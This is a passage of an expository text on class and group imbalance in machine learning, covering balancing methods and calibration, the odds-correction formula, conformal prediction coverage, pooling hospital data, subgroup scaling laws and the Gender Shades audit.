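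In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) asked whether balancing affects more flexible methods differently. They compared 30 combinations of balancing method and learning algorithm. The algorithms included random forests, which average many decision trees, and XGBoost, which adds trees one after another. They simulated 2,000 datasets for each of 18 settings, which varied in sample size, number of features and the share of patients with the event (2% to 50%).

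In every setting, the models without balancing were calibrated at least as well as the balanced ones. Balancing again inflated the predicted risks. Shifting all the log odds by one constant did not always correct the miscalibration, even though Carriero and colleagues chose that constant using the same validation data on which they then measured calibration, so balancing must have distorted some of these models in ways that a uniform shift cannot undo.

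*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on ten real clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. The table shows its XGBoost results for undiagnosed type 2 diabetes, which 4% of the 45,431 people in that dataset had. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better.

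| Training data | AUC | Brier score | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.83 | 0.027 | −0.20 |
| Minority copied | 0.83 | 0.162 | −3.27 |
| Majority subsampled | 0.83 | 0.184 | −3.42 |
| SMOTE | 0.82 | 0.043 | −1.81 |

Across the datasets, the AUC barely changed and the Brier score generally got worse. Subsampling noticeably improved the AUC in one case, a random forest that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care from 3.7 million measurements, of which 1.85% were low. Its AUC rose from 0.88 to 0.91, but its Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118. Andersen and colleagues suggest that with so much majority data, subsampling may have let the trees split on more useful features.

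### Correcting the odds after subsampling

Subsampling changes the data in a known way, so a simple formula can in principle undo its effect on the probabilities. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients (1%) have a disease. A researcher keeps all 100 and a random 100 of the 9,900 healthy patients, so 50% of the remaining patients have the disease. The share of healthy patients kept is β = 100/9,900 = 1/99.

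Consider all the patients with one particular set of features, and let p be their true probability of disease. The ill ones, a share p, all stay in the data. The healthy ones, a share 1 − p, shrink to β(1 − p). In the balanced data, the probability of disease for these patients is therefore

q = p / (p + β(1 − p)).

The corresponding odds are

q/(1 − q) = (1/β) × p/(1 − p).

Balancing has multiplied every patient's odds by 1/β, or 99. Solving for the true probability gives the correction:

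p = βq / (βq + 1 − q).

| Prediction after balancing | Corrected prediction |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1% |
| 90% | 8.3% |
| 99% | 50% |

In the simulations where 1% of people had the disease, there were 99 people without it for every person with it. The natural logarithm of 99 is 4.6, which explains the intercepts of −4.5 or lower. In the ovarian data, the ratio of benign to malignant tumours was 4.2 to 1, and its natural logarithm is 1.4, in the middle of the measured range.

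The formula also explains why balancing did so little for the ranking. Multiplying everyone's odds by 99 leaves the patients in the same order, so a threshold of 50% on the balanced model picks out the same patients as a threshold of 1% on the original one. In practice the match is approximate, because the balanced model learned from 200 patients instead of 10,000.

Here the researcher chose the factor by which the odds were inflated. Unequal response rates inflated the odds in the vaccination surveys in the same way, but that factor couldn't be determined from the responses alone.

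*Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford, 2024) credits the formula to Dal Pozzolo and colleagues and shows that it can fail for random forests. The researchers predicted wildfires started by people in part of Alberta, where only 0.06% of the training records contained a fire. They trained random forests on between 1% and 10% of the fire-free records and applied the formula to each model. The corrected models should all have predicted about the same number of fires, but the highest total was more than 40% above the lowest.

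One reason is that the formula magnifies small differences between high predictions. In a simulation that kept 3% of the majority class, the highest predictions from two random forests with slightly different settings were 0.984 and 0.952. The formula lowered these to 0.65 and 0.37. Phelps and colleagues recommend learning the correction from data instead, by comparing a model's predictions with actual outcomes.

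### Why the formula fails for SMOTE

SMOTE takes a minority patient with features x, picks one of the most similar minority patients, with features x′, and creates a new one at a random point between them:

new patient = x + λ(x′ − x), with λ drawn evenly between 0 and 1.

In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) found more than 34,000 works that cite SMOTE. From a random sample of 300 applications, they estimate that 37% apply it to the whole dataset before setting aside test patients. An artificial training patient can then be a blend of real patients from the test set, which makes the test results look better than they should.

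The correction formula works only if the ill patients in the balanced data resemble real ill patients, and interpolation can create ones that don't. Suppose two ill patients have blood readings of 4 and 8, while everyone with a reading of 6 is healthy. SMOTE may add synthetic ill patients with readings near 6. A model trained on this data predicts some risk of disease for real patients with a reading of 6. The correction divides their predicted odds by a constant, which lowers the predicted risk but cannot make it zero.

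In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) tested the formula on five public datasets with gradient boosting, the family of methods that includes XGBoost. Liu measured calibration error by sorting the predictions into ten bands and averaging the gap between predicted and observed frequencies. The error was 0.090 after SMOTE and 0.096 after applying the formula, which is not a significant change. Isotonic regression, which learns a rising step function from predictions to observed frequencies on held-out data, cut the error to 0.026. It also lowered the AUC from 0.863 to 0.835, partly because the held-out data were no longer available for training.

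Liu only hypothesizes that the change in what minority patients look like is a cause. SMOTE also often inflates the odds by less than the formula corrects for, and this simpler problem may have contributed. In Andersen and colleagues' diabetes data, the formula would lower the log odds by about 3.2. Subsampling shifted the calibration intercept by 3.2, so the formula would correct it almost exactly. SMOTE shifted the intercept by only 1.6, so the formula would overcorrect and make the predicted risks too low.

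In Liu's tests, SMOTE raised calibration error only slightly, from 0.052 to 0.061 on average over two kinds of model, while subsampling raised it to 0.186. On a dataset with 34 minority examples among 2,417, subsampling raised the error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the small training set of about 50 examples, because another random subset of that size gave an error of 0.397. But that subset was also balanced, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the small sample from the effect of changing the share of minority examples.

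### Why discarding majority data can still help

Image researchers lowered worst-group error by discarding majority data. Much of the apparent conflict with these results comes from a difference in aims. Worst-group error depends on yes-or-no answers at a fixed threshold, usually 50%. Balancing shifts the predicted probabilities for some patients or photographs across that threshold, which can improve the answers for the minority while making the probabilities much less accurate. Balancing lost most of its advantage when the clinical studies compared it with choosing a better threshold.

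The image researchers also got their largest gains when they balanced groups, not just classes. Making the groups equal in size weakens the shortcut itself, which changing the threshold can't do.

The models also differ. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues had at least 100 patients per feature in every simulation, so their conclusion that "outcome imbalance is not a problem in itself" may not apply to models with much less data per feature. Large networks fit almost every training image, and when a model fits its training data that closely, a maximum-margin boundary can miss nearly all of a small minority class unless someone shifts it. The forest that ranked patients better after subsampling may be an intermediate case, since many forests grow each tree until it fits its training data exactly.

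An engineer who wants both good answers and good probabilities can balance the groups, then recalibrate on held-out data with the real proportions. But a single recalibration curve will not fix the model in the first table. That model gives both groups 90% confidence, which matches its overall accuracy, so the curve would leave every prediction at 90%.

### When reweighting moves errors onto a small group

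Some reweighting methods aim to treat groups more equally. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) studies a common one that weights the training examples to make illness and group membership statistically independent. In one simulated setting, a minority group made up 20% of 10,000 people. The disease affected 13.5% of the minority and 10% of the majority.

In the whole population, 10.7% of people are ill, compared with 13.5% of the minority. To make the minority's rate match the population's, the method gives each ill minority member a weight of 10.7/13.5, or 0.79, and each ill majority member a weight of 1.07. The model then learns to predict lower risks for the minority, even though the minority has more disease.

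The share of ill minority members whom the model missed rose by 6 percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. The gap in miss rates between the groups narrowed, but roughly three quarters of that narrowing came from missing more cases in the minority. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Ionescu and colleagues found the same pattern with six kinds of classifier.

The simulated diagnoses were all accurate. If doctors had missed many cases in the minority, its recorded disease rate would have been too low, and the same method might have partly corrected the error.

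### A guarantee that held only on average

Conformal prediction protects against overconfidence in a different way. It gives each new case a set of possible labels and guarantees that, on average, a chosen share of these sets contain the true label. For a 90% guarantee, the researcher finds the cut-off that the model's probability for the true label reaches in about 90% of held-out cases. The set for a new case contains every label whose probability reaches that cut-off. When there are two possible labels, a set with one is a confident answer and a set with both is an uncertain one. The guarantee holds even if the probabilities are wrong, as long as the new cases come from the same population as the held-out ones.

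*A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov, 2026) tested this on models that predict the properties of possible drugs. The table shows how often the sets contained the true label when the target was 90%. The last column gives the result with a separate cut-off for each class.

| Property | Minority share | Minority coverage, one cut-off | Minority coverage, separate cut-offs |
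|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks an enzyme linked to Alzheimer's disease | 46% | 89.4% | 89.3% |
| Enters the brain | 23% | 64.8% | 90.3% |
| Triggers a cell stress response | 16% | 38.9% | 89.4% |
| Failed clinical trials because of toxicity | 8% | 4.2% | 94.6% |

For entry into the brain, overall coverage was 90.2%, which met the 90% guarantee. Coverage was 98.1% for the majority and 64.8% for the minority, the compounds that don't enter. As in the invented table, the difference in group size explains the gap. The majority was 3.26 times as large, so each point of its coverage above 90% was offset by about 3.3 points below 90% for the minority. When a minority makes up less than 10% of cases, a model can get every minority set wrong and still meet a 90% guarantee, and the toxicity model came close to doing so.

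The usual summary figures didn't show how poorly the model for entry into the brain did on minority compounds. Its calibration error was only 0.041, and when it gave a single label, it was right 89.7% of the time overall but only 58.4% of the time on minority compounds. Part of this gap would appear even with perfect probabilities, because the results are grouped by true label, but a chemist searching for the rare class still needs to know how often the model misses it.

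Using a separate cut-off for each class, known as class-conditional or Mondrian conformal prediction, restored the minority class's coverage by making the prediction sets larger. For toxicity, the average set grew from 0.99 to 1.75 labels, so most sets contained both possible labels.

Each separate cut-off also needs enough held-out cases. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, predicted how 4,591 Americans answered a survey question and divided the respondents into 12 groups by race and education. With one cut-off for everyone, the gap in coverage between the best- and worst-covered groups averaged 13.5 percentage points, and separate cut-offs widened it to 14.7. Some of that gap is chance, because the test groups were small too. Under a single cut-off, the groups' average coverage over 100 random splits ranged only from 86.7% to 92.3%.

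The smallest group had about 32 people for setting its cut-off, so the result depended on the third most extreme of their scores. Rafe and Das then blended each group's cut-off with the overall one, giving the group's own value a weight of n/(n + 50), where n is its number of held-out people. The gap returned to 13.3 points, about where it had started. Adding people from the larger groups would make the overall cut-off more stable, but the small group's own cut-off needs more people from that group.

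## Adding patient records from another hospital

A hospital that has treated too few patients of a particular kind can ask other hospitals for their records. The new records may include more of these patients, but they also reflect the other hospitals' scanners, disease rates and record-keeping, and a model can learn those along with the signs of disease.

### One hospital against two

*When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used four public collections of chest X-rays to test the effect of adding data from another hospital: MIMIC, CheXpert, NIH and PadChest. Each has between 100,000 and 243,000 images. The researchers trained each network to predict one of nine yes-or-no labels, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart.

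For each label, the researchers trained one network on images from a single hospital and another on those images plus a second hospital's. They tested both networks on new images from both hospitals and measured accuracy in four groups: people with and without the labelled condition at each hospital. With four starting hospitals, three possible additions for each, and nine labels, they made 108 comparisons.

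The two-hospital networks had an advantage because their training data was more like the test data, but their worst-group accuracy was still lower in 47 of the 108 comparisons. When the researchers cut the combined training set to the size of the original one, that share rose from 43% to 51%. So the larger sample helped, but often not enough to offset the harm from mixing hospitals.

Worst-group accuracy was low throughout, with a median of 36% for an enlarged heart and 16% for pneumonia, so these networks were far from usable for that group. Compton and colleagues contrast their results with a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues, in which combining data from two hospitals improved average accuracy on a test set drawn from both.

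### How disease rates make the hospital a shortcut

In CheXpert, 26% of the X-rays are labelled as showing oedema (fluid in the lungs), compared with 1.2% in PadChest. Before anyone examines the image, the odds of oedema are therefore 28 times as high for a CheXpert X-ray. Suppose an X-ray shows signs that are 20 times as common in people with oedema as in people without it, at both hospitals. An ideal model would multiply the starting odds for the X-ray's hospital by 20, then convert the result to a probability.

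| Training data | CheXpert patient | PadChest patient |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert only | 88% | 88% |
| Both, hospital not recognisable | 81% | 81% |
| Both, hospital recognisable | 88% | 20% |

The 20% estimate is correct if PadChest's disease rate stays the same. It also lowers the error on PadChest patients with this kind of X-ray from 80% to 20%, because most of them don't have oedema. But the model now misses every patient who does, with 80% confidence, while the CheXpert-only model would have caught them all. Average error falls and worst-group error rises, even though the model has made the best use of its data.

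Using a patient's hospital to predict disease is more harmful if disease rates later change, or if the model relies on the hospital instead of learning the signs of disease. Image classifiers can make the same mistake with any shortcut that holds for most of their training data.

Compton and colleagues found that a simple linear classifier could identify the source hospital almost perfectly from the internal representations of networks trained to detect disease, even for hospitals absent from the networks' training data. The same representations gave only 70% to 80% accuracy on the disease itself. Networks trained directly to identify the source could separate MIMIC and CheXpert images from NIH and PadChest ones with 99.6% accuracy, using only an 8-by-8-pixel patch from the centre of each image.

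This doesn't prove that the disease networks used the hospital to predict disease. That shortcut would correctly classify sick people at the hospital with more disease and healthy people at the other, and misclassify everyone else. In 37 of the 47 comparisons where worst-group accuracy fell, accuracy rose for the first set of patients and fell for the second. This is better evidence of the shortcut, because learning better signs of disease would not normally lower accuracy for either set.

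The harm was usually greater when the added hospital had a lower disease rate than the original one. Adding NIH lowered worst-group accuracy in 59% of cases, compared with 33% for MIMIC. The shortcut may not be the only reason, because adding a hospital with less disease also makes the condition rarer in the combined data. This pushes the predicted probability for more sick patients below the 50% threshold, even if the model can't tell the hospitals apart.

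The effect also depended on the condition. Adding another hospital's records nearly always helped the network detect an enlarged heart but often made it worse at detecting pneumonia, even though the rates of both conditions vary widely between hospitals. Compton and colleagues suggest that an enlarged heart is easier to see, so the network relies less on other clues.

### When balancing the disease rates helped

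To remove the link between hospital and disease, the researchers discarded healthy patients from the hospital with less disease until both hospitals had the same disease rate. For pneumonia in MIMIC and NIH, this means dropping about four fifths of NIH's images to raise its rate from 1.3% to 6.8%.

Balancing improved worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 comparisons where adding a hospital had done harm, but only 33 of those balanced networks beat the network trained on one hospital. Balancing made the result worse in 26 of the 61 comparisons where adding a hospital had not done harm, probably because it threw away useful images. It did harm less often, in 16% of all comparisons, when the balanced and unbalanced two-hospital training sets were the same size.

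Balancing helped most when the disease rates were far apart. Part of that gain may come from the threshold, as in the clinical studies of balanced data. Compton and colleagues did not test whether lowering the threshold on the network trained on unbalanced data would work as well.

They also cite a theoretical reason why balancing can fail. Balancing removes the overall link between hospital and disease, but the two can still be related among patients with similar images if those images don't fully reveal the hospital. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. For that label, the network's representations revealed the hospital 93% of the time, compared with 99% for other labels.

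### A larger sample against a closer match

Even when a model learns no shortcut, records from another hospital can bias its estimates for the hospital that will use it. Suppose 10% of one hospital's patients have a complication, compared with 12% at another. The first hospital could estimate its rate from its own records alone, or it could add nine times as many records from the second.

| Own records | Typical error, own records only | Typical error, pooled records |
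|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 points | 2.1 points |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | 1.8 points |

Pooling moves the expected estimate to 11.8%, however many records there are. If the hospital has 100 records of its own, pooling still helps because it reduces random error by more than it adds in bias. With 1,000, the hospital would get a more accurate estimate from its own records alone, even though the pooled estimate would have a margin of error only a third as wide. As in the vaccination surveys, the larger dataset would make a wrong estimate look more certain.

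Shen and colleagues call the choice between these two kinds of error the data addition dilemma. They demonstrated it by predicting income in South Dakota from American census data. They trained models on all 4,000 South Dakota records, then added 12,000 from California. For four of the five kinds of model, all but XGBoost, accuracy on South Dakotans fell by 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points, and accuracy on the worst-served racial group fell too. When they instead added records from both states in a fixed ratio, accuracy in South Dakota rose steadily.

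### Choosing the closest hospitals

Shen and colleagues proposed choosing source hospitals by how closely their records resemble the target hospital's. An engineer trains a simple classifier to tell the target hospital's records from a candidate hospital's. For each of the candidate's records, the classifier estimates the probability that it came from the candidate, and the average of these probabilities is the candidate's score. A score near 0.5 means that the two hospitals' records look alike, and a score near 1 means that they are easy to tell apart. The engineer then adds records from the hospitals with the lowest scores.

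Researchers tested the score on 12 American intensive care units, using models that predicted which patients would die. The score correlated only modestly (−0.30) with the change in AUC when a model trained at one hospital was moved to another, so it accounted for about 9% of the variation. Differences in age, sex, race and death rates did not correlate significantly with that change.

At hospital 199 (the database identifies hospitals only by number), a logistic regression model trained on local patients had an AUC of 0.842. Adding records from the three closest hospitals raised it to 0.855, and adding records from the three most distant ones lowered it to 0.826. But adding the records from the three closest hospitals also reduced accuracy for the worst-served racial group from 0.750 to 0.500. At hospital 443, adding records from the three closest hospitals raised accuracy for the worst-served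 group from 0.583 to 0.833.

These changes may come from only a few patients. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (Tan, Shen and Chen, 2026) lists the racial groups at the same 12 hospitals. Of the 2,529 patients at Hospital 199, 42 were Black and 48 were recorded as "Other". A test set of 400 would include about seven Black patients and eight recorded as "Other". In a group of eight, two patients would account for a fall from 0.750 to 0.500.

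Tan and colleagues then measured how new data affected each racial group. In one experiment they added 1,000 patients from one hospital to 1,000 from another. At hospital 458, every added hospital raised accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but nearly every one lowered it for "Other" patients. The change in a group's share of the training data did not predict whether accuracy for that group would improve. In another experiment they added only the new hospital's patients from a single racial group, usually far fewer than 1,000. Neither the similarity score nor the number of patients added predicted the change in that group's accuracy.

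When the added patients came from all groups, the best source hospital raised accuracy by an average of 4.2 percentage points for Black patients and 6.1 for "Other" patients, while the worst lowered it by 4.1 and 3.4. Adding another hospital's records can therefore help small groups, but the researchers identified the best and worst sources from the results, so chance alone would produce some of the gap between them.

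Only one measure, mean discrepancy, tracked the changes. It is the gap between the share of a group that the model predicts will die and the share that does. If 10 of 100 patients die and the model predicts two deaths, it must be wrong about at least eight patients, so its accuracy cannot exceed 92%. Some of the correlation between mean discrepancy and accuracy therefore follows from arithmetic. Measuring the gap also requires training a model on the new source and knowing the outcomes of patients in the group.

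### Where pooling has helped

Pooling has been most useful at hospitals with little data of their own. In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026) used 122,251 intensive care stays from three American health systems to predict 12 outcomes. Training on one system's full data gave an average AUC of 0.810, and training on all three raised it only to 0.816. When they restricted the local data, a model trained on the other two systems generally did better than a local model until the local model had roughly 3,000 patients to train on.

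*Exploring the limits of localization* reports a similar pattern for acute kidney injury. A model trained on one hospital's data was not the best option at any of the 23 hospitals, and five had too few cases to train their own model for at least one severity of injury. In *Development and validation of random-forest based federated ensemble learning algorithms*, which covers delirium in 11 Austrian hospitals, the model trained on all the hospitals' data also did best.

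Other combinations made models worse. *Enhanced Malignancy Prediction of Small Lung Nodules in Different Populations* compared a model trained on CT scans from two populations with models trained on each population alone. The pooled model's sensitivity was 42.6% lower in one population and 29.1% lower in the other, so it missed more cancers in both. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* found that training on seven hospitals together helped both academic and community hospitals, but fine-tuning the model on increasing amounts of community data steadily made it worse at academic hospitals.

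Similarity between sites doesn't fully explain which sites gain from borrowing data. *A Multisite Super Learner for Survival Prediction with Limited Target-Site Data* (2026) tested a method that borrows data from other sites to predict dementia at ten sites. The method beat the comparison method at six sites and was level or slightly worse at four. Site G had a very close match among the other sites but gained little, while site B had no close match and still gained.

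Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Pooling* that one sufficiently remote source can greatly increase the error of a pooled average, however many sources the average already includes. A strict similarity rule, which accepts only sources near the current centre, bounds that harm. But it could also exclude a hospital that is unusual because it treats many of the rare patients.

### Correcting for local rates openly

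If hospitals differ mainly in how common a condition is, an engineer can adjust for this directly instead of leaving the model to infer it from scanner marks. In *ARMD-Predict*, Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026) did this for antibiotic resistance at four medical centres. Like the correction after subsampling, their formula multiplies every patient's predicted odds by a constant, in this case the odds of the condition at the local hospital divided by its odds in the training data. Applied to the CheXpert-only model in the oedema example, the formula lowers the PadChest patient's predicted probability from 88% to 20% without using any PadChest images.

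The formula reduced average calibration error from 0.061 to 0.037 at hospitals that were left out of training and whose resistance rates differed from the training rate by at least three points. The test favoured the formula because it used each hospital's true resistance rate, which a real user would have to estimate. The formula also assumes that resistant infections look the same in every hospital's records, and that non-resistant infections do too.

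Adding each patient's hospital to the pooled model's inputs changed the AUC by less than 0.001. The hospital could still have mattered to the probabilities, because the researchers measured AUC within each hospital, where a uniform shift in the odds cannot affect it.

### Data about cases that never occur

A new source can also contain conditions that the target hospital never sees. Karr and Ruane (2026), in *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance*, studied an extreme version of this with DNA. Their classifiers identified which of three viruses a short stretch of DNA came from. They started with a training set of 5,869 stretches and added DNA from other viruses and bacteria, most of it from a bacterium linked to gum disease. The 6,000 test stretches still came only from the three viruses.

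Adding about 491 irrelevant stretches was enough for a decision tree to assign 107 of the test stretches to the gum bacterium. As the researchers added more, the bacterium came to account for most of the predictions. A neural network stopped predicting two of the three viruses after the smallest addition, but it was a very small network with default settings, so that result may not apply to larger ones.

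The classifiers' answers also became more stable. Before the addition, changing a single letter of the DNA changed the answer for many test stretches, but afterwards it hardly ever did. Anyone who treated this stability as confidence would have trusted the classifiers more as they got worse, which Karr and Ruane call a "false sense of security". They didn't measure whether the predicted probabilities also rose.

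### What to check before adding a source

The first step is to compare how often each outcome occurs at the two hospitals and how each hospital defines and records it. If the rates differ greatly, a model could reduce its training error by recognising which hospital a record came from. If the definitions differ, the same label may mean different things at each hospital, and balancing the rates won't correct that. There should be a reason for including any outcome that occurs only in the new hospital's records.

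An engineer can then test whether a classifier can identify a record's source, a method that *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) traces to Torralba and Efros. Compton and colleagues ran the test separately on sick and healthy patients so that the classifier couldn't use the disease as a clue. The test needs little data; Shen and colleagues found that scores based on 50 records had a correlation of 0.955 with scores based on 2,000. A classifier will usually be able to identify the source of X-rays, so it helps to look for the cause. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points to the breathing tubes and chest drains that are often visible in intensive care images and signal how ill a patient is.

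None of these comparisons reliably predicts how the new records will affect predictions for a small group. To find out, the engineer has to train the model with and without them and test both versions on each group of the target hospital's own patients. Comparing the versions at the same false-alarm rate shows whether one is worse or only needs a different threshold. Checking calibration within each group shows whether wrong answers have become more confident.

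The trial also needs enough patients from the small group. If a model is correct for 75% of them, the standard error of that figure is 15 percentage points with eight patients and about 4 with a hundred.

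## Adding examples of the rare group itself

The most direct way to reduce a model's error on a rare group is to collect more examples of that group from the population where the model will be used. Unlike data pooled from several hospitals, these examples don't introduce new scanners or disease definitions. They often reduce the group's error greatly, but sometimes they help no more than other new data would.

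### A scaling law for each group

*Representation Matters* proposes a formula for how a group's error depends on the training set. If there are n examples in total and n_g of them belong to the group, then

group error ≈ σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ.

The first term falls as the number of training examples from the group grows, and the second falls as the total number of examples grows. The last term, δ, remains even with unlimited data. The constants σ, τ and δ can differ between groups, but in the basic version the exponents p and q are the same for all groups.

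A linear model shows where the first two terms come from. Suppose two groups share d weights, but each has its own intercept. Examples from either group help estimate the shared weights, so the error from those weights shrinks like d/n. Only a group's own examples help estimate its intercept, so the error from the intercept shrinks like 1/n_g.

As an illustration, suppose the minority makes up 10% of the population and each group's error is 2/√n_g + 3/√n + 0.05.

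| Training set | Minority error | Majority error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: 9,000 majority, 1,000 minority | 14.3% | 10.1% | 10.5% |
| 1,000 more majority examples | 14.2% | 9.9% | 10.3% |
| 1,000 more minority examples | 12.3% | 10.0% | 10.2% |

Adding the minority examples lowers the minority's error by 2 percentage points, about 14 times as much as adding the same number of majority examples. Unlimited majority data would lower the error only to 11.3%, and about 2,100 more minority examples would achieve the same result.

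The formula cannot describe cases where adding majority data makes predictions worse, because neither of its first two terms can rise as the dataset grows. *Representation Matters* reports such a case in a collection of skin-lesion images from several studies. The largest study, SONIC, supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, all of them benign. Leaving SONIC out raised the AUC from 0.890 to 0.905 on images from the other studies. A model trained with SONIC could lower its loss by recognising that study's images, much as the X-ray networks could by recognising the hospital, but *Representation Matters* does not test whether this caused the lower AUC.

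### Why the best mix can favour the minority

In the table, the extra minority examples also lower the average error more than the extra majority examples do. One more example of a group lowers that group's error by about pσ²/n_g^(p+1), and the average weights this reduction by the group's population share, γ. If the training set mirrors the population, n_g equals γn, so the reduction in average error is proportional to γ^(−p). With p = 1/2, one more example from a group with a 10% share lowers the average error three times as much as one more from a group with a 90% share.

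For a training set of fixed size, the average error is therefore lowest when each group's share of the data is proportional to

(γσ²)^(1/(p+1)).

In the example, the minority should make up 19% of the training set, nearly twice its population share. With 10,000 examples, moving from 10% to 19% lowers the minority's error from 14.3% to 12.6% and raises the majority's from 10.1% to 10.2%. The average error falls by only 0.07 points, so the mix affects the minority's error far more than the average.

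This result depends on the constants. If the majority's σ² were more than three times the minority's, the best mix in this example would under-represent the minority.

### What the experiments found

The researchers tested the formula on five datasets: photographs of animals and vehicles, skin lesions, book reviews, online courses and incomes. They varied each group's share of the training set from 0 to 100% while keeping the set's size fixed, then added runs with other sizes. They fitted the formula to the results, letting the exponents differ between groups.

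The fits differed widely between datasets. In the photographs, where the task was to tell whether the subject moves by air or land, the error on a group depended almost entirely on the number of training photographs from that group. Ten times as many animal photographs cut the error on animals by about two thirds. In the book reviews, the total number of reviews mattered more than the number from each genre. In the skin-lesion data, adding images of people under 55 did little to reduce the error on older people, but adding images of older people did reduce the error on the younger group.

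At each mix, the researchers also compared ordinary training with reweighting and, for the two image datasets, group DRO. These methods helped most when one group was almost absent from the training set. At the best mix they helped little, and reweighting raised the error on book reviews. The mix affected performance more consistently than the training method did, partly because reweighting, like copying rare cases, adds no information.

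The formula was less useful for planning what to collect. The researchers fitted it to a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews from each of two genres, then used it to choose the mix for a larger training set. On average, this mix gave a lower error on the less accurately predicted genre than equal shares or population shares did. But the recommended share of one genre in a set of 40,000 reviews ranged from almost 0% to 82%, depending on which of ten pilot samples was used.

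Chari, Ba and colleagues (2022), in *MIME*, found that including a second group in the training data can improve accuracy on the first group too. They call this effect Minority Inclusion for Majority Enhancement, where "minority" means the group on which the task is harder, whatever its size. They think it occurs because more of the harder group's examples lie near the decision boundary, where examples are most useful for locating it. On five datasets, they replaced some of the easier group's training examples with examples from the harder group, keeping the total fixed. Accuracy on the easier group rose by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points on average.

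Those figures are probably too high, because Chari and colleagues compared the best of several mixes with a single training set that left out the harder group, and chance alone would often make one of the mixes look better. The effect also requires the groups to have similar boundaries between classes. When the researchers trained a classifier to tell male from female chickens, replacing photographs of chickens with photographs of humans only made it worse.

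### When a group's share hardly matters

*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (December 2025) shows that many groups gain almost nothing from a larger share of the training data. The researchers trained models on random samples from four datasets: coloured handwritten digits, chest X-rays, skin lesions and online comments. They then fine-tuned each model on training sets of equal size in which a group's share rose from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points. They repeated this nine times for each way of dividing the data into two groups.

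The table shows the estimated gain in a group's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) as its share goes from 0 to 100%. The figures are percentage points, averaged over the two groups.

| Data | How the researchers divided it | Whole model fine-tuned | Last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Source of the images | 12.9 | 2.0 |
| Skin lesions | Place on the body | 8.2 | 1.0 |
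| Skin lesions | At random | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| Comments | Mention of sexual orientation | 9.4 | 0.0 |
| Chest X-rays | Frontal or side view | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| Chest X-rays | Gender | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Chest X-rays | Race | −0.3 | −0.2 |

The random division has a true effect of zero, so it gives a sense of the noise. By that standard, the gains for gender and race in the X-rays are negligible. Because the total was fixed, this means that X-rays of men were about as useful for women as X-rays of women were. More X-rays of women could still help them.

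The researchers propose that a group's share matters when the model represents that group differently from the others. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, which its last layer uses to make a prediction. The researchers compared these lists between groups for inputs with the same label and measured the difference by total variation distance. This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any one event, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

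Suppose two groups have the same mix of labels, and the distance between their representations is at most ε for each label. Then any last layer's accuracy on each group is within ε of its overall accuracy. Changing the training mix can therefore change a group's accuracy by at most 2ε more than it changes overall accuracy.

This bound is too loose to predict much in practice. The measured distance between digits below five and the rest was 0.17, so the bound would allow a change of 34 points. The distance between red and green digits was about half as large, close to the distance between random groups.

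The experiments are better evidence. Accuracy on low or high digits dropped sharply when the fine-tuning data contained few of them, but accuracy on each colour hardly depended on that colour's share of the data. On the other three datasets, groups with larger distances were also more sensitive to their share. The correlations between distance and sensitivity ranged from 0.33 to 0.93 when the researchers fine-tuned whole models or trained them from scratch. A group's rarity in the first round of training, its initial accuracy and its class imbalance did not consistently predict sensitivity, although initial accuracy and class imbalance were strong predictors for the comments.

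In a more direct test, the researchers trained a model to keep the groups' representations closer together. The distance fell by about 13%, and the effect of a group's share on accuracy fell from 1 point to roughly zero. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because the original effect was so small.

They also tried to fit the scaling law from *Representation Matters* and got unstable results. For the X-rays of women, the estimate of τ was 3,137 with a standard deviation of 13,746. The error changed so little that many combinations of constants fit the data about equally well, even though the law can describe a group whose share doesn't matter by setting σ to zero. They used straight lines instead, which are stable but can't show how quickly the gains from more data run out.

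### Face analysis before and after an audit

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) audited three companies' commercial programs that label a face as male or female. Existing test sets contained few women with darker skin (4.4% of the people in one set, IJB-A). Buolamwini and Gebru therefore assembled official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, 21% of them women with darker skin.

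The first test took place in spring 2017. All three companies had released new versions before a second test in August 2018, which Raji and Buolamwini (2019) describe in *Actionable Auditing*. The table shows the error rates in the first test and the percentage-point gap between the two groups in both tests.

| Company | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
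|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 0.0% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.8% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.7% | 0.3% | 34.4 | 16.7 |

The error on darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 points. The error on lighter-skinned men, already almost zero, did not rise. Overall error on the photographs fell by 5.7 to 8.3 points.

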